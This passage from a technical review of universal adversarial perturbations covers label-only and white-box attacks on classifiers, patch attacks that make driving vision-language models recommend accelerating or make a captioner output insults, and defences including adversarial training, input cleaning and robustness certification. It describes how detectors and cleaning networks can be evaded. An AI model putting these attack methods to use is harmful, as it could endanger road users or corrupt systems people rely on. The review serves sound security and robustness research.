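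R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of the similarity for encoder i, so it is high when v has not yet fooled that encoder. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely chosen, where n_i is the number of times it has chosen encoder i and n is the total number of choices. Greedy aggregation updates v on the images that v does not yet fool, and this attack similarly works mainly on the encoders that v does not yet fool.

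Huang and colleagues found that a single vector worked on encoders outside the pool and on large vision-language models. It disrupted classification, image search, captioning and question answering more successfully than six earlier universal attacks. The attack transferred better when the pool was larger. The number and variety of encoders seem to matter more than the selection rule, which was not the main reason for the attack's success.

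### Finding a boundary from labels alone

Some models return only a label, with no scores or gradients. An attacker can still find the decision boundary by asking for the labels of well-chosen inputs. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, do this for one image at a time:

1. Take the image x and another image with a different label. Query the point halfway between them, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap by a factor of about 1,000 and give a point x_B very close to the boundary.
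2. Add N small random vectors η_i to x_B and query each result. Let ρ_i be +1 if the label differs from that of x, and −1 if it is the same.
3. Estimate the boundary normal as the direction of (1/N) Σ ρ_i η_i.
4. Move from x along this direction until the label changes. This usually gives a closer boundary point, from which the estimate can start again.

The average in step 3 works because, near a flat boundary, the vectors that change the label point partly towards the far side and the others point partly away from it. Reversing the second group makes all the vectors point partly towards the far side, and their components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel in the average. HopSkipJump, the strongest earlier attack of this kind according to Rahmati and colleagues, also estimates a gradient from labels.

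GeoDA keeps DeepFool's central idea of approximating the decision boundary as flat, and two of DeepFool's three inventors helped develop GeoDA. Rahmati and colleagues proved that GeoDA converges to the shortest ℓ2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded.

However, the estimated normals are very noisy. For a flat boundary and a number of queries N much smaller than the number of dimensions d, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is roughly 0.8√(N/d). With 1,000 queries and 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is 0.065, which is an angle of about 86 degrees. Getting within 60 degrees would take about 79,000 queries. GeoDA reduces the problem by using only low-frequency noise, which lowers the effective number of dimensions. It can also favour a direction taken from another model that the attacker can inspect.

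No published attack seems to have pooled such estimates into a universal vector. In principle, GeoDA could replace DeepFool inside the greedy loop. One pass over 10,000 images, at 1,000 queries per image, would take 10 million queries.

Pooling the estimated normals from different images would help because their errors are independent and tend to cancel, while any direction the normals share adds up. If all 10,000 images had the same normal, the average estimate would have a cosine of about 0.99 with it, even though each estimate alone is almost useless. But real normals agree only partly, and even the sum of DeepFool's white-box steps was a poor universal vector, so the attack would still need the greedy loop's repeated corrections.

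### A universal attack that sees only labels

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, used a simpler method that searches for v directly. Each iteration picks a pattern of thin diagonal stripes, tries adding it to v and subtracting it, and keeps whichever version changes more labels in the sample. A momentum term carries earlier changes forward, and a projection keeps v within its ℓ2 limit. They chose stripes because the early layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to them. With 500 images and 1,000 iterations, the search needs about a million queries, but adding v to a new image needs none.

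The table compares the success rates of this search and two white-box attacks on ImageNet, all using 500 images and VGG-16. The rates are percentages of the images that the network originally classified correctly.

| Attack | Access to VGG-16 | VGG-16 | Transfer to ResNet-50 | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy aggregation | White-box | 57.78 | 28.25 | about 3,930 |
| Singular vectors | White-box | 56.43 | 30.95 | about 4,270 |
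| Stripe search | Labels only | 77.36 | 43.14 | about 3,910 |

Surprisingly, a search with so little information beats two white-box attacks. However, greedy aggregation is known to do badly with 500 images, and Wu and colleagues did not include loss maximisation in the comparison. The norms are also nearly twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 2,000. When Wu and colleagues reduced the vector's norm to about 1,120, its success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 8%.

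They computed a vector for each of five networks by querying it, then tested every vector on all five. On VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet, the vector computed on VGG-16 did better than the network's own vector. On ResNet-101, for instance, the VGG-16 vector's rate was 38.4%, compared with 32.8% for the network's own. These results conflict with their reason for querying the target directly, which was that transfer weakens an attack. Much of the effect may therefore come from the stripes, which disturb many convolutional networks, rather than from anything specific to the network being queried.

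Wu and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier running on Microsoft Azure, without knowing its design. Their vector fooled it on 83.1% of digits with a norm of 4.73. A version that chose its changes at random, without stripes or momentum, fooled it on 44.9%. A transferred greedy vector fooled it on 56.2%, with a larger norm of 7.11. The target was the example model from an Azure tutorial, so a commercial image service might be harder to fool.

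### Captioning and driving models

Some recent attacks use patches instead of a faint pattern over the whole image. A patch covers a small area, but the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount, so the usual limit on the perturbation's norm does not apply.

*CaptionFool* (2026) uses patches to make BLIP, an image-captioning model from 2022, produce a caption of the attacker's choice. The attack changes seven squares of 16 by 16 pixels, about 1.2% of the image. It picks the squares that BLIP's attention layers weight most heavily across a batch of images, then follows the gradient of the loss for a target caption such as "a picture of a balloon". Both steps require white-box access. Patches computed on 20 images were tested on 50 new ones, where the average success rate was 94% for harmless words, 96% for insults and 95% for offensive slang. With three squares instead of seven, the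 averages were between 46% and 61%. BLIP was the only model attacked, so the results do not show whether the patches transfer to other models.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) mainly study transfer in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. In a driving simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter by a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. They attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that use camera views of the road to recommend an action in words. The attack tries random variations of the patch and moves towards those that bring the model's answer closer to a dangerous one, such as advice to accelerate. It estimates a loss gradient from about 6,000 queries per patch and takes no steps towards a decision boundary.

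The table shows how often each patch produced the dangerous advice at the crossing, in per cent.

| Patch computed for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

On the motorway, the patches succeeded 61.7% to 74.3% of the time on models they were not computed for. A patch optimised for all three models at once succeeded 63.5% to 69.8% of the time. The paper's headline range of 73% to 91% is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one. The paper gives this ratio as 0.85 for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, but it should be 1.01, because the patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD.

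Fernandez and colleagues ran each test five times. Their control runs had no patch, so the tests do not show how much an ordinary advertisement in the same place would affect the advice. Each patch also only has to work on successive views of one scene, which is easier than working on thousands of unrelated photographs.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, returned to a small change over the whole image, of at most 2 or 5 brightness levels out of 255. They attacked three driving networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle and an acceleration. The attack is white-box and follows the gradient of a combined loss, adjusting the weights of the steering and speed terms so that neither dominates.

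UniAda caused an average steering error of 29.2 degrees in one network, 25.6 in another and 3.5 in the third. It pushed the steering more than 3.5 degrees off on 96.3% of images, though this figure is unlikely to apply to the third network. The attack computes a new vector for each of 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames, and the results come from those same videos, so they do not show that v would work on another road.

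A boundary step would still be possible for a model that predicts a steering angle instead of a class. If the attacker wants to change the predicted angle m(x) by *a* degrees, the boundary is the set of points where the change equals *a*. The shortest step to its linear approximation is a∇m/‖∇m‖². UniAda lowers its loss over all the frames instead of computing this step.

### A shared direction for channel decoders

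Radio transmitters add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. A program called a decoder makes these corrections, and some recent decoders are neural networks. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) looked for one vector that would disrupt such a decoder when added to every received signal. They limited the vector's length to 0.1% of the signal's.

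One of their two universal attacks is ordinary loss maximisation. The other pools the gradients for individual signals, much as the 2016 analysis pooled boundary normals. Let q_i be the gradient of the loss for signal i, after averaging over small random noise to make the loss smooth. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, moving a distance α along a unit vector u raises the loss by at least

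α(u·q_i) − βα²/2

The best distance is α = (u·q_i)/β, which guarantees a gain of (u·q_i)²/(2β). The best shared direction therefore maximises the sum of (u·q_i)² over all signals. It is the first singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the q_i, also known as their first principal component.

This derivation lets α be negative, so it finds only a universal direction, but the attack adds the same vector to every signal. The vector still worked well in the experiments. The table shows how often CrossMPT, a transformer-based decoder, failed on a short code at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB.

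| Added to the signal | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random vector | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal vector from loss maximisation | 1 in 640 |
| Universal vector from the principal component | 1 in 340 |
| Per-input perturbation | 1 in 26 |

The principal component beat loss maximisation for both neural decoders on every code tested. But the size of the effects is puzzling, because even a random vector of the same length made failures five times as common. It should have made almost no difference, since the ordinary channel noise in this test is about 450 times as large.

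The vectors transferred between neural decoders but only weakly to classical decoders, which follow fixed rules. Lei and colleagues used loss maximisation to compute a universal vector on a neural decoder called ECCT, with a longer code, and tested it on three other decoders. The failure rate of CrossMPT, also a neural decoder, rose from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 880. The rates for the two classical decoders rose only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,700 and from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 11,000.

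### Features that must obey rules

An attacker can change each pixel of an image separately, but the columns of a database often depend on one another. In a loan application, for example, the debt-to-income ratio must equal the debt divided by the income. A perturbation vector that breaks these rules may change the classifier's label but produce an application that a simple check would reject.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* looks for the shortest vector that changes the labels and keeps the rules for every row in a sample:

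minimise ½‖v‖² subject to g(x_i + v) ≤ b and y f(x_i + v) < 0 for all i

The function g expresses the rules, f is the classifier's score, and y is +1 or −1, depending on the class that all the sample rows share. The attack turns each condition into a penalty, raises the penalty's weight while v violates the condition, and updates v by gradient descent on all rows together. Like DeepFool, it minimizes the perturbation's norm, but it does so for one vector shared by all rows and without DeepFool's boundary steps.

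The comparison included two other attacks, greedy aggregation with DeepFool and ConAML. ConAML uses a similar loop but adjusts its steps to respect linear rules. The table gives the percentage of new rows for which each attack changed the label and followed the rules. The last column is for a version of the new attack that computes a separate perturbation for each row.

| Data | Greedy aggregation | ConAML | New attack, universal | New attack, per-input |
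|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 45.2 |
| Network traffic | 4.4 | 10.3 | 58.3 | 83.8 |
| Medical devices | 0.0 | 35.1 | 75.4 | 97.8 |
| Water treatment | 0.0 | 10.7 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| Water distribution | 0.0 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 25.6 |

Greedy aggregation's vectors may have changed labels despite scoring zero, because a changed label does not count if the row breaks a rule. ConAML's results show that steps inspired by DeepFool can be adapted to follow rules, but it was less successful than the new attack and needed far more computation, taking 416 seconds on the medical-device data compared with under 4.

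Some rules are much harder than others to satisfy with one vector. If a total must equal the sum of two other columns, adding 2 to the total and 1 to each of the others keeps the rule in every row. But if a column must equal the ratio of debt to income, adding 5 to the debt raises that ratio by 0.10 for an applicant with an income of 50 and by 0.05 for one with an income of 100, so no fixed change to the ratio column is right for both. This probably helps explain why the universal attack succeeds on only 2.9% of loan applications, while separate perturbations succeed on 45.2%.

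## Can a model be made to resist universal perturbations?

Training can make a network far more resistant to universal perturbations, though it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Proving that no universal perturbation will fool the network is much harder, and the methods for doing so work only on small networks.

### Training on a fixed pool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first attempt in 2016. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F by greedy aggregation, then trained the network for five more epochs. Each training image had an even chance of staying clean or receiving one of the ten at random. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the shortest length that changed the label, because adding it at full strength led to more overfitting.

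They then computed a new universal perturbation for the fine-tuned network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning, with ten new perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network, gave 80.0%, and no further round brought the rate below 76.2%. The error on clean images rose slightly.

This defence is weak because the defender chooses the pool before training and the attacker computes v afterwards. A network has many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, so resisting ten of them gives little protection against another. Suppose training made a network completely insensitive to ten perpendicular directions, and a new perturbation had a normalised inner product of 0.1 with each (the highest value found between GoogLeNet's perturbations). The ten directions would account for 10 × 0.1², or 10%, of the new perturbation's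 squared length, so 95% of its length would remain.

### A game between the weights and the perturbation

A better defence keeps changing the perturbation while the network learns. Shafahi and colleagues turned their loss-maximisation attack into a training method with the objective

min_w max_{‖v‖_p ≤ ξ} (1/N) Σ_i L_w(x_i + v, y_i)

where w stands for the network's weights. This is a two-player game in which one player adjusts the weights to lower the loss and the other adjusts v to raise it. Other researchers had already described the defence as a game, but their methods ran many attack steps for every change to the weights. Shafahi and colleagues found that one step was enough:

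1. Take a batch of images and add the current v to each.
2. Change the weights slightly to lower the loss.
3. Change every entry of v by the full budget, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip v to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

With a budget of 8, an entry of the perturbation v can go from −8 to 0 after one batch and to 8 after the next, so the network is trained against a perturbation that keeps changing. Training on CIFAR-10 took 80,000 batches, which allowed far more variety than a pool of ten perturbations. The network was less robust when Shafahi and colleagues used steps proportional to the raw gradient instead.

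Universal adversarial training takes about twice as long as ordinary training, because each batch needs one gradient for the weights w and another for the perturbation v. Per-input adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about four times as long as the universal method. A faster version of the universal method computes both gradients in one backward pass and updates w and v together, so it takes almost no longer than ordinary training.

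The table gives the percentage accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The last column shows accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | Per-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Per-input, fast gradient sign | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Per-input, PGD | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
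| Universal, Adam steps | 94.3 | 91.6 | 2.6 |
| Universal, sign steps | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5 | 86.1 | not reported |

Universal training with sign steps lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, while per-input PGD training lowered it by about 8. The PGD-trained network lost only about one more point under the universal attack, so it resisted universal perturbations at least as well as the universally trained network. The advantage of universal training came mainly from its higher clean accuracy.

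Greedy aggregation lowered the universally trained networks' accuracy even less, to 93.3%. A defender who tested only with DeepFool steps would therefore have slightly overestimated the networks' resistance. The newer attacks that use harder training images might lower the 2018 figures further.

Universal training reduced clean accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 10, it raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack, with a clean accuracy of 48.4%. The gap in protection between the two versions was much larger than on CIFAR-10.

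Universal training can also help an attacker who has no access to the target. Per-input perturbations computed on a universally trained CIFAR-10 network reduced the average accuracy of three other defended networks to 40%. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network reduced it only to 70%. An attacker could therefore apply universal training to a stand-in for the target and compute the perturbations on that network.

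### How per-input and universal robustness are related

If no perturbation within the budget changes the label of an input x, then a universal perturbation within that budget cannot change it either. For the same network, norm and budget, accuracy under the worst universal perturbation is therefore at least as high as accuracy under the worst per-input perturbations. This explains why per-input PGD training also protects against universal attacks. However, such training may fail for large budgets. Shafahi and colleagues could not train an ImageNet network to resist per-input attacks with a budget of 10.

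A model that resists universal perturbations can still be vulnerable to per-input ones. The network trained with Adam steps kept 91.6% accuracy under the universal attack but only 2.6% under the per-input attack.

The gap can be even larger in principle. Imagine 10,000 images, each at a distance of 1 from its own flat boundary, with the boundaries' normals all perpendicular to one another. An attacker who perturbs each image separately can fool the classifier on all of them with perturbations only slightly longer than 1. A universal perturbation of length 10 can fool it on at most 100 images, or 1%, because the perturbation needs a component of at least 1 along the normal for each fooled image, and the squares of these components cannot add up to more than 10².

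This limits what DeepFool can show about universal robustness. Since v can only fool images whose true distance to the boundary, Δ(x), is no more than ξ,

fooling rate ≤ P( Δ(x) ≤ ξ )

If 70% of images were known to lie further from the decision boundary than the perturbation budget, no universal perturbation within that budget could fool the model on more than 30% of them. DeepFool cannot show this, because the distances it finds are only upper bounds on the true ones.

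With a budget of 10, an image with a DeepFool distance of 12 may still be unsafe, because the true distance could be 5. A DeepFool distance of 3 proves that a per-input attacker can fool the classifier on that image, but not that a shared vector can fool it on most images.

A rise in the average DeepFool distance after a defence is therefore only weak evidence of universal robustness. The boundaries may have moved away from the images, or DeepFool may have become worse at finding them, for example because the defence made the gradients misleading. Even exact distances would prove little for an undefended ImageNet network, because the usual universal budget is many times the average DeepFool distance. Almost every image is then close enough to a boundary for the inequality to allow a fooling rate near 100%.

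### Cleaning or screening the input

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and process the image first. In 2018, Akhtar, Liu and Mian proposed the perturbation rectifying network, which is designed to remove a universal perturbation from the image. They trained it on universal perturbations computed for the classifier it protects. A detector is instead meant to recognise perturbed images so that the system can reject them.

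The difficulty is that a cleaning network g followed by a classifier k is just another classifier, k(g(x)). An attacker who knows g can compute gradients through both networks and attack them together:

maximise (1/N) Σ_i L(g(x_i + v), y_i) subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

Greedy aggregation also works when a cleaning network g is placed in front of the classifier k, with DeepFool searching for the boundaries of the combined classifier k(g(x)). To evade a detector, the attacker can add a penalty that grows with the detector's score for how likely the input is to be adversarial. A cleaning network trained on precomputed perturbations may also fail on new ones, like the network trained on a fixed pool.

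Shafahi and colleagues object that an attacker who knows about such a defence can easily get around it, though they note that the evidence comes from per-input attacks. A universal attacker has a harder task because one vector has to survive the cleaning on most images, so the per-input results don't show how well the rectifying network would resist universal attacks. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, reports that similar defences, such as input transformations, denoisers and detectors, have repeatedly worked against known attacks and then been less effective against stronger or better-tuned ones.

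### Proving a lower limit on accuracy

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Certification is instead an attempt to prove that no perturbation within the budget can push accuracy below a certain level. Any per-input certificate also covers universal perturbations of the same size, but may greatly understate the network's resistance to them.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, developed the first certification method for this problem that works on an already trained network. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even for one image and a small network, so they compute a lower limit. For each image i, let m_i(v) be the lead of the correct class over a rival class when the attacker adds v. They find a linear function that stays below this lead for every v within the budget:

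m_i(v) ≥ a_i·v + b_i

If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, the network is guaranteed to classify the image correctly. A per-input method assumes the worst v for each image separately. With an ℓ∞ budget, the right-hand side then becomes b_i − ξ‖a_i‖₁, where ‖a_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of a_i.

A shared v usually can't be the worst choice for every image at once. Suppose v is a single number between −1 and 1, and two images have lower limits of 0.5 − v and 0.5 + v, where a positive limit guarantees correct classification. The first limit falls to −0.5 at v = 1, and the second falls to −0.5 at v = −1, so a method that treats each image separately guarantees an accuracy of 0%. But the first limit is positive unless v is at least 0.5, and the second is positive unless v is at most −0.5. No v meets both conditions, so at least one image is always classified correctly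 and the guaranteed accuracy is 50%.

If both limits were 0.5 − v, considering the images together would gain nothing, because v = 1 would be the worst choice for both. The method therefore helps most when images are vulnerable in different directions. The shared directions that make universal perturbations possible also reduce the method's advantage over per-input certification.

Zeng and colleagues find the worst v for a whole batch by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record whether each image is certain to be classified correctly and which rival class is most dangerous. The number of these variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network.

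The tests used batches of 100 images. For one ordinarily trained MNIST network, considering the images together rather than separately raised the guaranteed accuracy from 69.0% to 78.7% at a budget of 6/255, and from 40.7% to 52.0% at 8/255. For a larger MNIST network at 8/255, both methods guaranteed 0%. The linear approximations become less accurate as a network grows, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the larger network is easier to fool.

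### From a batch to all inputs

A certificate for 100 images does not directly apply to new ones. To extend it, Zeng and colleagues consider the vector v* that lowers accuracy the most over all possible inputs. The batch's accuracy under v* can't be below its guaranteed minimum. If the batch is a random sample, its accuracy under v* is probably close to the accuracy under v* over all inputs. Subtracting an allowance for sampling error from the batch's guaranteed minimum therefore gives a guarantee for the whole distribution.

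Their formula gives an allowance of about 11.5 points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000, at 90% confidence. Using 1,000 images, they concluded that the MNIST network's accuracy would stay above 84.7% under any universal perturbation within a budget of 6/255. Even after subtracting the allowance, this is higher than the 78.7% for batches of 100, probably because it is harder to fool the same share of a larger batch with one vector.

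### Tighter bounds

This method gets its linear functions by analysing each image separately. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, choose them jointly. Their program, RACoon, is designed for networks with ReLU activations, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive values unchanged. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below this function, so there are many valid linear functions.

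RACoon gives each image in a small group a weight λ_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and looks for a choice of α and λ that satisfies

Σ_i λ_i b_i − ξ ‖Σ_i λ_i a_i‖₁ ≥ 0

If it finds one, no v within the budget can fool the network on every image in the group. In the two-image example, equal weights make the slopes cancel, so the average lead is 0.5 for every v and at least one image must have a positive lead. RACoon passes the improved linear functions to a mixed-integer program like the earlier one.

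The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, that three methods guarantee under the worst universal perturbation. The batches contained 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images. "Interval" training teaches a network to keep its predictions stable when every pixel can vary within a range.

| Data and training | Budget | Images separately | Images together | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 20/255 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
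| MNIST, interval | 51/255 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, per-input PGD | 3/255 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, interval, small network | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, interval, medium network | 3/255 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 |

For the small CIFAR-10 network with interval training, considering the images together helped only when RACoon also chose the linear functions jointly. RACoon took less than 12 seconds for ten CIFAR-10 images, but Banerjee and Singh say it does not scale to ImageNet networks.

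Splitting the problem into cases improves verification further by reducing the error in the linear functions. A ReLU is exactly linear if its input is known to be positive or negative, so a verifier can treat the two possibilities separately. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh apply this to universal perturbations in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*.

Splitting all the images together keeps the constraint that they share v, but the number of cases grows quickly. With ten images, allowing just two cases per image produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined cases. With the same total, splitting each image separately would allow about 102 cases per image but would make less use of the shared v. RABBit does both and combines the results in one mixed-integer program, which gives tighter guarantees than either approach alone.

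*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a verification problem into cases according to the difference between a neuron's values for two inputs. This solved more problems than splitting on individual neurons. However, the researchers tested it on global robustness, which requires similar inputs to give similar outputs throughout a region, rather than on universal perturbations. They describe proofs that relate several runs of a network as "much underexplored".

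### Training for provable resistance

A network can resist every known attack and still be hard to prove robust. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) therefore introduces CITRUS, a training method that makes robustness to universal perturbations easier to prove.

CITRUS computes a perturbation for each image in a batch. It then adds to each image the perturbations computed for the other images and draws a small box around each result. It tracks the range of values every neuron can take within the box and uses these ranges to compute a pessimistic loss, which training then reduces. CITRUS leaves out an image's own perturbation because one that fools only that image is of little use to a universal attacker.

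The table shows the results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The guaranteed accuracy is an average over sets of five images, with the worst v for each set.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training | 94.3 | 0.9 |
| Per-input certified training (SABR) | 52.4 | 41.6 |
| CITRUS | 63.1 | 39.9 |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation | 50.2 | 40.1 |

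Leaving out each image's own perturbation raised clean accuracy by about 13 points and hardly changed the guarantee. Even so, CITRUS's guarantee came with much lower clean accuracy than universal adversarial training achieved.

Universal adversarial training has a guaranteed accuracy of 0.9%, but an attacker may not be able to reduce accuracy to that level. Shafahi and colleagues measured 91.6% under attack for a network with the same clean accuracy. The two figures differ partly because the certificate underestimates robustness, and partly because a separate v for every five images can do more damage than one v for the whole test set. The attack may also have missed the most harmful vector.

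Xu and Singh warn that CITRUS could give a false sense of security where attackers are able to compute a perturbation for each input.
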